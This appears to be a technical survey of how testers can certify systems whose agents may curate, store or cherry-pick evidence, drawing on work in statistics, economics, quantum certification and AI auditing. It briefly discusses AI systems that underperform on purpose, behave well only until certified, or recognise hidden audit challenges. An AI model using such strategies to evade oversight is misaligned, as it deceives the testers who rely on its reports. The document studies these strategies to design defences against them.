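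A more detailed record gives better protection. An agent that can store outputs can report any kind of outcome up to k times as often as its system produces it, so it can imitate an honest record if k is greater than Gao's distinguishability factor. For failure rates of 1% and 10%, that factor is 1.1 if the record shows only passes and failures, but 5.5 if it also shows which tasks were hard. With the more detailed record, an agent with the bad system and five outputs per report can raise the share of its reports that are successes on hard tasks to 10% if it can store outputs, and 9.6% if it can't. Both are below the 11% of an honest good system, so the test still works.

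An agent can store outputs for later only if an old output can pass for a new one. A researcher can hold back a paper from a productive year and submit it in a less productive one, but a firm cannot file last quarter's accounts as this quarter's. If the tester's requests do not tie an output to a particular round, the agent can also stockpile outputs before the test begins.

### Discarded rounds in quantum certification

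Physicists face a similar problem when they try to certify that a device uses quantum effects. *Adversarial Stress Tests for Quantum Certification* (Sanz and Smerzi, 2026) examines a task in which a sender receives two random bits and may pass on only one bit. An experimenter then asks the receiver for one of the original two, chosen at random. If the sender always passes on the first bit, the receiver is always right when asked for that bit and right half the time when asked for the other, so the average score is 75%. No classical device can do better, so a higher score is evidence of quantum communication.

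Experimenters discard some rounds, for instance when a detector fails to register anything. Sanz and Smerzi let the decision to discard depend on the whole history, including the result of the current round. If the score counts only the remaining rounds, a classical device can reach any score up to 100%. Dropping 6.25% of the rounds, all of them failures, raises a score of 75% to 80%. If discarded rounds count as failures, no discarding rule can raise the score.

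The martingale bound then applies to all the rounds, even if the device and the discarding rule adapt to the past. Over 10,000 rounds, a classical device scores above 76.2% with probability at most 5%. The bound has to use each round's chance of success given the past. In an appendix, Sanz and Smerzi instead state it for the distance between the score and its overall expected value. That version fails when rounds depend on one another. If the first round is a coin toss and every later round repeats its result, the expected score is 50%, but the actual score is always 0% or 100%.

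History can still help a device if the questions are unevenly distributed. When 60% of the questions are about the first bit, a classical device that always passes on that bit scores 80%. Sanz and Smerzi simulated learning algorithms that tracked a slowly drifting imbalance. A careless evaluation that ignored discarded rounds and used the 75% limit falsely accepted these algorithms much more often than it did fixed strategies. None of the algorithms passed when every round counted and the limit matched the actual distribution of questions.

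To protect against storage, the tester has to count every trial and treat each missing outcome as a failure. The order in which the agent submits its successes then no longer matters. Counting every round is not enough, because the agent submits a report in every round and nothing appears to be missing.

### Tests that allow any dependence

The martingale bound requires a limit on each round that holds whatever happened in earlier rounds. Cavalar, Goldin and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptographic Conditions for Efficient Testing of Distributions and Quantum States*, ask what a tester can achieve without such a limit. The tester knows a target distribution and must decide whether a batch of samples came from it. In the easier version of the problem, which they call selective soundness, the samples are independent draws from one distribution. A good test then almost never accepts a source that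 differs substantially from the target.

Adaptive soundness allows the source to produce the whole batch at once, with the samples depending on each other in any way. The tester judges the source by the distribution of one sample picked at random from the batch. The difference between this distribution and the target is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any single event. If the difference is at least ε, her test should accept with probability at most about 1 − ε.

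For ε = 10%, this promise allows false acceptance 90% of the time, but Cavalar and colleagues show that no test can do much better in general. If a source produces a perfectly good batch with probability 1 − ε and an entirely bad one with probability ε, a test that always accepts good batches will accept the source at least 1 − ε of the time, however large the batch.

The same argument applies to failure rates. Suppose that on ten days out of eleven, chosen at random, a system behaves like the 1% system, and on the remaining day it fails every time. Its overall failure rate is exactly 10%. If a one-day test accepts the honest 1% system 95% of the time, it accepts this one at least 86% of the time, even with a million trials and no curation. The martingale bound does not help, because after a few successes the tester can be almost sure that the system is not failing every time that day, and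 the chance that the next trial fails is then only about 1%.

The tester can solve this problem by spreading the test over separate days, if the days are independent. Suppose she runs 100 trials on each of 100 days, fails a day if it has more than three failures, and accepts the system if at most five days fail. Both error probabilities are then below 5%. Cavalar and colleagues use the same idea to prove that any distribution with an adaptively sound test also has a selectively sound one. But she can't even estimate the source's overall distribution reliably from a single batch, because a batch from a good day looks the same whether bad days come once in eleven days or every other day.

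Curation remains a problem even for a test that meets this standard, because adaptive soundness applies only to the samples the tester receives. If an agent curates its samples so that a 10% system looks like an honest 1% system, the test correctly accepts the samples, but its verdict does not apply to the system.

The positive results in Cavalar and colleagues' paper assume that the source has limited computing power. A test that must work against every possible source may need exponentially many samples in the length of each output, or about 10^15 for outputs of 100 bits. If the source can run only for a limited time, polynomially many samples are enough, even when they depend on one another. The test compares the length of the shortest description of the whole batch with the length expected if the batch came from the target. A batch from another source usually has a shorter description,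 because one can specify the program that produced it, and any dependence between the samples shortens the description further.

Finding such descriptions can take an impractical amount of computation. Cavalar and colleagues prove that every classical distribution a computer can sample efficiently has an efficient test if and only if one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, do not exist. Modern cryptography assumes that they do. If so, a source can imitate a sufficiently varied target by replacing its random bits with pseudorandom ones, and no efficient test will detect the difference. Pass-or-fail reports are too simple for this trick, and the tester can compare their frequencies directly.

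## Charging for attempts so that bad systems stay away

The tests so far try to tell unacceptable systems from acceptable ones after the agent has submitted its reports. A tester can also try to keep agents with unacceptable systems from applying. If applying is expensive and a bad system has only a small chance of passing, an agent that knows its system is bad will lose money on average by applying. The tester then doesn't have to detect false claims.

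### The ratio of cost to reward

Suppose entering the test costs the agent C, acceptance is worth R, and a bad system passes with probability α. An agent with a bad system expects a profit of αR − C, which is negative if α is below C/R. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) proposes this ratio as the error level for tests of new drugs. The ratio is about 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually precedes approval.

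*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a trial costs $10 million and the test approves 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million and stays away. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million, so it runs the trial. If 20 ineffective drugs are then tested for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs are ineffective. If the regulator approves only 0.5% of ineffective drugs, the company again expects to lose $5 million, even with approval worth $1 billion.

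A low false acceptance rate therefore limits how many bad systems pass and also discourages their agents from applying. This partly answers the earlier worry about a tester who faces a hundred bad applicants for every good one. If C/R is above her 1% bound, the bad applicants have no reason to apply.

An earlier draft, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014), uses this effect to explain why regulators limit false acceptances first and worry about false rejections second. Bad ideas are easy to invent, so a lenient test could attract an almost unlimited number of them. If the regulator only weighed the two errors against each other, taking their size into account, a 5% test would make sense only if she considered false acceptances 102 times as bad as false rejections. Considering them three times as bad would justify a 34% test.

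A regulator who prepares for the worst possible mix of applicants should therefore set the level at C/R. If she has some idea of the mix and expects some good applicants, she should be slightly more lenient, because passing more good proposals is worth letting in a few bad ones. Tetenov shows that her best level approaches C/R as the share of bad potential applicants approaches 100%.

The regulator has to commit to her rule. If it keeps bad applicants away, every applicant has a good product, and she would be tempted to approve even products that fail the test. Bad applicants who foresaw this would apply.

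### Paying the agent according to the evidence

The C/R rule requires the tester to know R. Bates and colleagues avoid this by letting her cap the agent's profit. The agent chooses a "licence" from a menu, pays C and runs the trial. The licence sets the most the agent may earn for each possible result. Agents with unacceptable systems stay away if every licence on the menu is worth at most C to them on average.

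Dividing such a licence by C gives an e-value, a score that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis here is that the system is unacceptable. A high score is evidence that the system is acceptable, because an unacceptable system scores 100 or more at most 1% of the time.

If a good system fails 1% of trials and a bad one fails 10%, the tester can start the score at 1, multiply it by 1.1 for each success and divide it by 10 for each failure. The bad system's average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so its expected score stays at 1 however many trials the agent runs. The good system's average multiplier is 1.09. If the agent pays $10 million for 100 trials and two fail, the score is about 114 and the agent may earn up to $1.14 billion. If four fail, the agent may earn only up to $9.4 million, less than it paid.

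Bates and colleagues prove that a menu protects the tester against every mix of applicants if and only if each licence is C times an e-value. Any other menu harms her if enough bad agents apply. They recommend offering all such licences, because a larger menu attracts more good agents without letting bad ones profit. If the tester's benefit from a good product rises in proportion to the licence, no other safe menu does better.

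An agent that can earn at most R will choose an all-or-nothing licence from this menu. It receives R if the results are sufficiently more likely for its own system than for a bad one, and nothing otherwise. The cut-off is set so that a bad system would pass with probability C/R, which is 1% for a cost of $10 million and a market of $1 billion. An agent with the 1% system would then choose almost exactly the rule from the first section, which allows three failures in 100 trials. In a $100 million market, the agent would choose a rule that allows about five. The tester doesn't need to know the size of the market, because it is in the agent's interest to choose the right level.

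The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not cap profits, so Bates and colleagues also ask whether its existing standards deter companies from testing placebos. They simplify those standards to three rules and assume the trials cost $50 million in total.

| Rule for approval | Chance that a placebo passes | Expected profit if approval is worth $1 billion | If worth $10 billion | If worth $100 billion |
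|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both significant | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Two trials, either one significant | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The first rule deters companies with placebos unless approval is worth more than $80 billion, but the third stops deterring them at about $1 billion. The third is looser than the FDA's usual practice, though the agency did approve the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a significant result and one without. These figures are less reassuring than Tetenov's 15% because Bates and colleagues consider cheap trials and very profitable drugs, which are what a company with a placebo would look for. The figures leave out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful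 drugs, all of which make bluffing less attractive.

### Trial size, private doubts and honest claims

A test can also be too strict. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025), the agent decides whether to enter and how many people to include in its trial, paying a fixed cost plus an amount per person. Hossain and colleagues find a critical error level below which no product worse than the existing standard enters. Lowering the error level further cannot reduce false approvals, which are already zero, but it drives away more good products. The regulator should therefore never set the error level below the critical one.

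This level is another form of C/R. A product exactly as good as the standard passes with probability α whatever the trial's size, so its maker would choose the smallest trial allowed. The maker breaks even when α equals the cost of that trial divided by R.

Hossain and colleagues estimate the critical level from public figures on drug costs and revenues. For heart drugs, the median fixed cost is $141 million and the median revenue is about $3.56 billion, so the fixed cost alone is 4% of revenue. They conclude that the usual 5% level is about right for a drug with median revenue. For a cancer drug that earns about $5 billion, the critical level is between 10% and 20%, so a 5% test would keep some effective drugs off the market.

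The match with 5% is weak evidence that the FDA has found the right level. The cost and revenue figures are rough, and companies may have adjusted their trials and prices to the existing rule. The comparison also treats approval as a single test at 5%. If the FDA requires two significant trials, a placebo passes far less often, and under the same model the agency deters more of the effective drugs than a single test at 5% would.

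Developers are often unsure whether their product works. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025) show how a tester can make them reveal their doubts by offering contracts that differ in strictness, entry cost and reward. Suppose that a lenient test costs $24 million to enter and passes 5% of ineffective products and 80% of effective ones, that a strict test costs $10 million and passes 1% and 56%, and that passing either is worth $100 million.

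A developer who thinks its product has an 80% chance of being effective has a 65% chance of passing the lenient test and a 45% chance of passing the strict one. It expects to earn $41 million from the lenient test and $35 million from the strict one, so it chooses the lenient test. A developer who puts the chance at 20% would expect to lose $4 million on the lenient test and to gain $2 million on the strict one. A developer who knows its product is ineffective would expect to lose money on either test.

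Shi and colleagues describe all the menus that separate developers in this way. With such a menu, the tester achieves the same error rates as if she knew what each developer believes about their product, and the menu can cost her barely more than offering everyone a single contract. Confident developers gain mainly from an easier test, which also suits the tester because their products are more likely to work. But she must control the strictness, the cost and the reward. If the market fixes the reward, she can separate only some kinds of developers, and only with some tests.

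The tester may also want the agent to report the size of its product's effect. Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, shows that ordinary e-values encourage exaggeration. Suppose the agent pays a cost C and earns C times a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under the claimed effect and under no effect. If the true effect is 0.5 and the noise has a variance of 1, an honest claim earns 1.28 times the cost on average, but a claim of 2 earns 2.72 times. Understating the noise is worse because it can make an ineffective product profitable. If the true effect is zero and the variance is 2, an agent that claims an effect of 1 and a variance of 1 earns 1.65 times its cost on average.

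Ramdas constructs contracts that remove both incentives. For normally distributed results, one contract compares two bell-shaped scores, the first centred on the claimed effect and the second on zero. The agent's expected reward is then highest when it claims the true effect, even if neither side knows how noisy the results are. If the tester knows only that results can't be negative and have a finite average, she needs two independent observations. With a single observation, an honest claim can be the agent's best choice only if some contract on the menu pays less than it safely could.

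### Free attempts

These contracts assume that the agent pays for the trial and that the tester sees its result. Ramdas requires the agent to make its claim before a verifiable experiment and suggests that a contract probably won't work if the agent manipulates the data.

Suppose again that entry costs $10 million, acceptance is worth $1 billion and a bad system passes 0.5% of the time. One attempt loses $5 million on average. Now suppose the $10 million is a single fee paid in advance, and the agent can then run the trial three times in private for free. Its chance of having a passing result to submit is 1 − 0.995³, or 1.49%. That chance is worth $14.9 million, so entering brings an expected profit of $4.9 million. With two free attempts, the agent would fall just short of breaking even. If the fee were due only on submission, the agent would submit only a passing result, so it would pay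 the fee 1.49% of the time and expect a profit of about $14.8 million.

If the agent has to pay $10 million for each trial, repetition doesn't help, because each trial brings only a 0.5% chance of $1 billion, which is worth $5 million. The tester must therefore charge for trials, not submissions. If she can charge only one fee in advance, she has to make the test stricter as the number of possible free attempts rises. For ten attempts, the false acceptance rate has to be about 0.1%. If she can charge only for submissions, no false acceptance rate above zero will keep bad agents away, because they pay only once they have a passing result.

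A researcher who tests many hypotheses creates a similar problem. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, find that the less research costs rise with the number of hypotheses, the more the tester needs to correct for that number. If costs rise in proportion to the number of hypotheses, she needs no correction. If the total cost is fixed, she should divide the permitted error rate by the number of hypotheses, as in the Bonferroni correction.

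Charging for whole trials is not enough if the agent can select outputs within each trial. The agent with the 10% system needs about 110 runs to produce 100 reports that look like those of an honest 1% system. At $100,000 per run, this costs $11 million instead of $10 million. The bad system then passes 98% of the time, for an expected profit of about $970 million. The α that the tester compares with C/R must be the false acceptance rate after any selection by the agent.

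Bates and colleagues extend their contracts to trials in stages, which can handle selection within a trial if each run counts as a stage. The agent pays before each stage, and the result multiplies its licence by a new e-value. An agent with a bad system cannot expect a net gain, even if it chooses when to stop or withdraws part of its profit early. But, as in the quantum experiments with discarded rounds, the tester has to see every result or treat a missing one as a failure.

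If runs are naturally expensive, their cost can deter an agent even when the tester can't count them. In Gao's setting, imitating 1,000 honest records of the 1% system takes the 10% system about 1,100 runs if the records show only passes and failures, and about 5,500 if they also show which tasks were hard. Suppose acceptance is worth $1 billion and requires a complete imitation. With the more detailed records, any cost between about $182,000 and $1 million per run makes imitation unprofitable but still lets an honest developer profit. With the simpler records, the cost would have to be between about $909,000 and $1 million per run, and the honest developer would spend almost all of the $1 billion on runs.

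The natural cost of testing gives little protection where tests are cheap, as they can be for AI developers who repeat evaluations in private. *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) studies an agent that can run a cheap, unrequested test and show the result only if it is favourable. Its main example is the US waiting list for liver transplants, where sicker patients have priority. Hospitals must update their patients' scores at set intervals but may do so earlier. They tend to report a deterioration promptly and delay reporting an improvement until the deadline.

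In a two-period model, a decision-maker may do best to ask for new evidence after a report that favours the agent, because the agent would otherwise have no reason to reveal that things had changed. If tests cost the agent nothing, she must also ignore any result she did not request.

### Who can imitate whom

A tester needs to deter only the agents that could pass for something better. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, study what economists call partial verifiability, where the messages an agent can send depend on its true type. If anyone can claim anything, the revelation principle holds, so whatever a tester can achieve, she can also achieve with a rule that makes agents report their types honestly. Green and Laffont work out when the principle still holds if only some types can imitate others.

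With three types of system, a tester may be unable to get the result she wants from a rule that leads every system to report truthfully. Suppose a poor system can pass for a fair one and a fair system for a good one, but a poor system can't pass for a good one. The tester wants to accept only fair and good systems. If she accepts every system that claims to be at least fair, poor systems get in by claiming to be fair. If she accepts only systems that claim to be good, fair systems get in by exaggerating, but poor systems can't get in. The second rule gives her the result she wants, but only because fair systems misreport.

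The difficulty disappears if a type that can pass for a second type can also pass for every type the second can imitate. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, make this assumption about AI systems. A more capable system can pass for a less capable one by underperforming, but a less capable system can't pass for a more capable one. They compare capabilities to certificates that an agent can withhold but not counterfeit. A tester who wants to accept only capable systems then doesn't need a fee to keep out the less capable ones.

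Curation can reverse this order. When the agent reports the better of two trials, the 10% system can pass for an honestly reported 1% system. Even by always reporting the worse of two trials, the 1% system's agent can show a failure rate of only 1.99%, too low to pass for an honestly reported 10% system. Because only the worse system can imitate the better one, a tester who can't prevent the selection has to make it expensive.

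### Unknown stakes and agents that ignore them

The main objection to deterrence is that it requires the tester to know the agent's costs and rewards, and the agent to respond to them. Bates and colleagues address the problem of knowing the rewards with a menu that lets the agent choose the right error level itself. This works only if the tester can enforce the cap on profits. Otherwise she has to estimate the reward R, and if she allows for the largest possible market, she will deter good products with small markets, such as drugs for rare diseases.

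She can narrow her estimate of R, because R is what acceptance is worth to an agent with a bad system, which may be much less than a good system would earn. Hossain and colleagues argue that an ineffective drug would rarely become a blockbuster, since doctors and regulators would usually discover the problem after approval. This argument is weaker for products whose failures are rare or hard to trace.

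Agents also differ in how they treat risk. A risk-averse agent with a bad system will stay away from any contract that offers it no expected profit, so the menu still deters it, though some cautious agents with good systems may stay away too. An agent that enjoys gambling or overrates its system may enter anyway. The limit on false acceptance still applies, but a 15% test can let through about one bad system in seven, compared with one in 200 for a 0.5% test.

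An agent that is unsure of its product's quality may expect to profit from a proposal that would harm the regulator on average, even if it calculates correctly. Tetenov shows that the C/R rule still keeps out such proposals if the results are normally distributed and the agent's reward does not rise ever more steeply with quality. In his counterexample, approval is worth nothing to the agent if the product is harmful, 1 if it is neutral and 10 if it is beneficial, and a trial costs 0.5. An agent that thinks its product is 90% likely to be harmful and 10% likely to be beneficial expects a profit of 0.34 from entering, because of the small chance of a large reward, while the regulator expects a loss.

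If the agent is the system itself, it may have no money to lose, and a fee charged to its developer will influence its reports only if it cares about the developer's losses. Even with ordinary companies, the tester can't easily check whether deterrence is working. As Tetenov points out, the tester never sees the applicants who stayed away, so she can't directly tell how many would come if she relaxed the test.

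## Letting the tester choose the evidence

Charging for attempts works only on agents that have something to lose. A tester can instead choose the evidence herself, and on one view this is the only way she can get a strong certificate. If the agent selects each report from just two outputs, she needs 299 reports instead of 29 to catch the 10% system. If the agent can also store successes, no number of reports is enough.

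This view goes slightly too far, because a test that records task difficulty still works when the agent picks each report from five outputs. But the tester then has to assume that the agent had no more than five to pick from, which she usually can't check. If she draws the sample herself, it doesn't matter how many other outputs the agent has.

### Controlling part of the sample

The tester only needs to control some of the reports. Suppose she collects 1,000 reports, 100 of which come from watching the system run once on each of 100 inputs. The agent chooses the other 900 and has stored enough successes to fill them. A system that fails 10% of the time will then show about 10 failures in her 100 reports and none in the rest. Its overall reported failure rate is about 1%, the same as for an honest acceptable system, so she can't use the total to tell them apart. But if she judges her own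 100 reports separately and allows three failures, her test is as reliable as one with honest reports.

She also has to control the right stage of the selection, because a random draw is of little use if the agent has already removed the failures. If the agent runs ten trials of the system with the 10% failure rate and lets her draw one output from the best five, she will see a failure about once in 32,000 draws.

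### Questioning an agent that knows more

In an interactive proof for distributions, the tester draws a few samples of her own and questions an agent that knows the whole distribution but may lie. Chiesa and Gur introduced the idea in 2018. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a buyer who wants to know whether a dataset is worth paying for before the seller hands it over.

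The protocol has to meet two conditions. Completeness requires that, if the distribution has the claimed property, the agent has some strategy that convinces the tester with probability at least 2/3. Soundness requires that, if the distribution clearly lacks the property, no strategy convinces her with probability above 1/3. Neither condition applies to distributions that nearly have the property, which fall within the safety margin. By repeating the protocol, the tester can make false acceptances, and false rejections of an agent that plays well, as unlikely as she likes.

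One of Canonne and colleagues' protocols is a guessing game. A seller claims that his records are very different from random noise that anyone could generate. The buyer secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she generates a record of noise, and if tails, she draws one from the real data. She sends the record to the seller, who has to guess where it came from.

If the real data are themselves noise, the seller can learn nothing about the coin from the record, and he is right half the time however much he knows. Otherwise, he does best by guessing "real" whenever the record is at least as probable under the real distribution P as under the noise distribution Q. If S is the set of records for which he guesses "real", he is right with probability ½(1 + P(S) − Q(S)). The largest possible value of P(S) − Q(S) is the distance d between P and Q, so his best success rate is (1 + d)/2.

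Suppose the buyer wants to accept data at a distance of at least 80% from noise and reject data at a distance of 10% or less. The seller can guess correctly at least 90% of the time in the first case and at most 55% in the second. If the buyer plays 20 rounds and requires 16 correct guesses, she rejects good data at most 4.3% of the time and accepts bad data at most 1.9% of the time. She needs at most 20 real records, however many possible records there are. Without the seller's help, the number she needs would grow almost in proportion to the number of possible records.

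### Claims that questioning does not help to check

But the seller can't reduce the number of samples the buyer needs if he wants to prove that his data are uniform, meaning that all k possible records are equally likely. She still needs on the order of √k samples, as many as she would need without him. Chiesa and Gur argue that she already knows what uniform data look like, so she can work out an honest seller's answers herself. If those answers let her use fewer samples, she could test for uniformity on her own with fewer than the minimum any such test requires, which is a contradiction. Canonne and colleagues add that several sellers with the same data help no more than one, because she can work out all their answers.

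The same argument applies to failure rates. A tester knows how outcomes are distributed for a system that fails 1% of the time, so she can work out how an honest agent would answer. Questioning the agent therefore can't reduce the number of trials she needs to distinguish that system from one that fails 10% of the time.

Questioning can save samples when the agent knows something the tester would otherwise need a lot of data to learn. Two examples are the support size of a distribution, which is the number of different values it can produce, and its entropy, which measures how evenly it is spread over them. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026) was inspired by Herman and Rothblum's result that, with N possible values, a tester working alone needs nearly N samples to estimate either quantity but only about √N to check an agent's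 claim about it. For a million values, that is about 1,000 samples instead of nearly a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The same method works for every property that depends only on how often values occur and not on which values they are.

The tester has to keep some of her random choices secret to get this saving. If she can send the agent only random bits that are independent of her samples, the best known method needs about N^(2/3) samples, or 10,000 for a million values. The guessing game also depends on secrecy, because a seller who could see the coin would always guess correctly.

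### Protecting the data on both sides

Checking a seller's claim can reveal much of what he is selling. Canonne and colleagues point out that the earlier protocols let the buyer learn how often every value occurs, even if she only wanted to know whether the data had a certain property. They adapt the guessing game so that she learns almost nothing else. The buyer first combines records so that the two distributions are almost completely distinguishable if the seller's claim is true. An honest seller then guesses correctly nearly every time, so she learns from his answers only how her coin landed, which she already knew.

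This protection requires a wider safety margin. If the buyer wants to accept data at a distance of 50% from noise, she can promise to reject only data at a distance below 25%, the square of 50%. The guarantee also assumes that she follows the protocol. No one yet knows whether the seller can have the same protection against a buyer who cheats.

Canonne and colleagues also consider a buyer who wants two datasets that complement each other. Each seller knows only his own data, and the two can't communicate while she questions them. If their distributions are far apart, the sellers can convince her of this with probability at least 2/3. If the distributions are identical, the sellers can fool her with probability at most 1/2, whatever they do. She needs only a constant number of samples, whereas without their help she would need on the order of k^(2/3). Neither seller learns much about the other's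 data from the protocol.

The tester may also want to keep her own samples private, because her questions can reveal them. Du and colleagues study protocols with differential privacy, which limits how much adding or removing one sample can change the probability of any exchange. For protocols with one question and one answer, they prove that strict privacy removes the advantage of secret questions. A strictly private question hardly depends on which samples the tester drew, so an agent that knows the distribution can nearly predict it. The tester could do about as well by sending the agent a public random string and letting it work out the question. Secret questions save samples only if she accepts a much weaker privacy guarantee.

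In all these protocols, the tester must have real samples that the agent did not choose. If the seller supplied the records for the guessing game, he could recognise them when they came back and always guess correctly.

### Fixing the evidence before the draw

A tester can get a random sample of data that only the agent holds if the agent first commits to the whole collection. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) describe a protocol for this, NoCherry, in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*. Their main example is a private AI benchmark, a set of test questions that its maintainer keeps secret so that developers can't train their models on them. A sample chosen by the maintainer might leave out bad questions.

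1. The maintainer computes a hash of each item, a short fingerprint that fixes the item's content without revealing it. Adding a secret random number to each item prevents outsiders from guessing the content and checking their guess against the hash.
2. The maintainer signs the list of hashes and sends it to several independent servers, which record when it arrived.
3. A few seconds later, a public beacon emits a new random number, which determines which items the maintainer must reveal. A network of independent parties runs the beacon, so no single party can predict or control the number.
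4. The maintainer reveals the chosen items. Anyone can check that they match the hashes and that the beacon's number selects them. A missing item counts as a failure.

The random number can be public because nobody knows it until the maintainer can no longer change the data. Election auditors likewise fix a list of ballots before drawing a public random sample from it.

If the agent commits to every output its system has produced, 29 randomly chosen outputs are again enough to catch the 10% system. Rare defects are harder to catch. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that revealing 10% of a collection exposes at least one bad item more than 99% of the time if there are 50, but only 10% of the time if there is one. Reviewers also have to recognise the defect when they see it.

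The protocol also can't show that the agent committed to the right population. An agent whose system fails 10% of the time can run two trials for each entry, keep the better output and commit to 1,000 of these. The tester then gets a random sample of a curated collection whose failure rate is 1%. Karamuk and colleagues leave this problem to the procedures around the protocol, just as election auditors rely on a separate check that the ballots are complete. For system outputs, such a check would have to establish that the agent recorded every trial it ran.

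The agent must also be limited to one commitment. Otherwise it could reorder the same data, register five versions and show the tester only the one with the most favourable draw. If a collection of 1,000 items contains 10 bad ones and the tester sees 100, the agent escapes detection 35% of the time with one commitment and 88% of the time with five. This is the problem of free attempts again, and a fee per commitment would help only if the agent couldn't register some commitments secretly.

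NoCherry's defence is to have each server accept only one commitment under a given name. The tester decides in advance which name and servers she will rely on, and after the draw she asks those servers what the agent registered. An agent that dislikes its draw can't claim that a server failed and start again. This works if at least one server is honest and the agent can't create new identities. In the deployment that Karamuk and colleagues plan, each institution takes part by invitation and has only one identity.

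Slow connections could also lead two servers to link the same commitment to different beacon numbers, which would give the agent a second draw. To prevent this, each commitment specifies which number will apply, and a server must refuse a commitment that arrives too late. In 630 trials with three servers on a local network, the servers that accepted a commitment always agreed on the number.

### Trials the agent cannot foresee

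A tester of a running system can hide her tests among ordinary trials. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers a tester who tosses a biased coin before each trial to decide whether that trial will be a challenge. If the chance of a challenge is 10%, about 100 of 1,000 trials will be challenges.

If the challenges are independent draws from a fixed population of cases, the failure rate among them is an unbiased estimate of the population's failure rate. If the system may change as the trials go on, the assessor can divide the number of failures by the expected number of challenges instead of the actual number. If 100 challenges were expected, 11 failures in 110 challenges give an estimate of 11%, not 10%. Over many repetitions, the average of this estimate approaches the system's mean chance of failing if challenged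 across all 1,000 trials.

The tester can also test hypotheses she wrote down beforehand. If she tests five at an error level of 1% each, the chance that she wrongly rejects at least one true hypothesis is at most 5%. But she learns only about the kinds of challenge she used, and Singh's result doesn't let her certify the individual system. The result assumes that she issues no certificates, because a system that knows its certificate is final can behave well until it gets one and badly afterwards.

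These conclusions require that the agent can't learn the result of the current coin toss before it acts. A public list of random numbers would fail this requirement if the agent could use it to work out which trials were challenges. The assessor also can't run ordinary trials and later pick some at random to serve as challenges, since this doesn't show that the agent didn't know which trials were challenges when it acted. *Blindfold* (2026) finds the same requirement for audits of AI agents, where the result of the toss must stay hidden until the agent has committed itself. A system that recognises challenges by their content could defeat the test without seeing the result.

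The agent can still pick the better of two outputs every time it faces a secret challenge. But if the tester hides the challenges among real uses, the agent has to give real users the better output too. The 10% system then fails users only 1% of the time, so the challenges accurately measure the service they receive.

### Audits that follow the results

A tester with free access to a system may prefer to choose her cases rather than sample at random. If she suspects that the system fails on a certain kind of question, she will test those questions first, use each result to choose the next case, and stop when she has seen enough. Ordinary significance tests don't account for these choices, and a tester who checks for significance after every case can greatly increase her rate of false alarms.

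*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses e-processes to keep the error bounds valid. An e-process is a running version of the e-values in Bates and colleagues' contracts, a score updated as evidence comes in. If the hypothesis being tested is true, the probability that this score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, regardless of how the tester decides when to stop.

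Suppose the tester requires a success rate of at least 90% in every subgroup of inputs above a certain size, and suspects that the system succeeds only 70% of the time in some subgroup. She starts with a score of 1, then multiplies it by 0.3/0.1 = 3 for each failure and by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 for each success. If every subgroup meets the standard, the average multiplier is at most 1, whichever subgroup she chooses next. Five failures in ten cases give a score of 69, which is enough to conclude that some subgroup falls short. Four failures give only 18, which is not enough, but she can keep testing without having to correct for already having checked the score.

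A tester who finds no failing subgroup may have missed one. Zhou and colleagues therefore test a second hypothesis, that her own search will settle on failing subgroups within a fixed number of cases. Rejecting it means the system has passed this particular audit. Passing shows that the system is robust in general only if her search would eventually find any failing subgroup that exists. Random sampling combined with a model that learns to predict failures can meet this condition in the long run, but an unsystematic search for weaknesses may not.

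In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, an audit sometimes reached a conclusion after about 20 cases. The audit can't measure the system's average performance, because the tester looked for difficult cases. The method also assumes that scores are independent given the inputs, so it doesn't solve the problem of adaptive soundness, where a source may make its outputs depend on one another.

### Testers without access or judgement

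Many testers can't choose the evidence in these ways. A regulator may be unable to run a company's system, or a buyer may have no way to tell good outputs from bad ones.

A tester without access to the system can't run secret challenges or an adaptive audit. She can still use committed sampling, because the agent keeps the data throughout, but someone else has to confirm that the agent committed to all of it. Canonne and colleagues suggest that a commitment could also supply the trusted samples for an interactive proof. This is realistic for the guessing game, which needs about 20 records, but much less realistic for a protocol that needs √k records, because the seller would have to give every buyer a large part of his data.

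They also suggest future work on a setting where the buyer has real samples in only some rounds. If the seller can't tell which rounds those are and loses by being rejected, his best strategy is to answer every question as if she had real samples. This would combine secret challenges with the deterrence of bad applicants.

Other testers can run the system but don't know which inputs it will receive in real use. *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* (Aaronson, Gur and colleagues, 2023) shows that an untrusted agent can help them too. The tester can look up the system's output for any input she chooses and can draw examples of real inputs. If there are n possible inputs, she can check a wide range of properties with about √n look-ups and √n examples, as long as the agent doesn't know which inputs she looked at. For a million possible inputs, that is about 1,000 of each.

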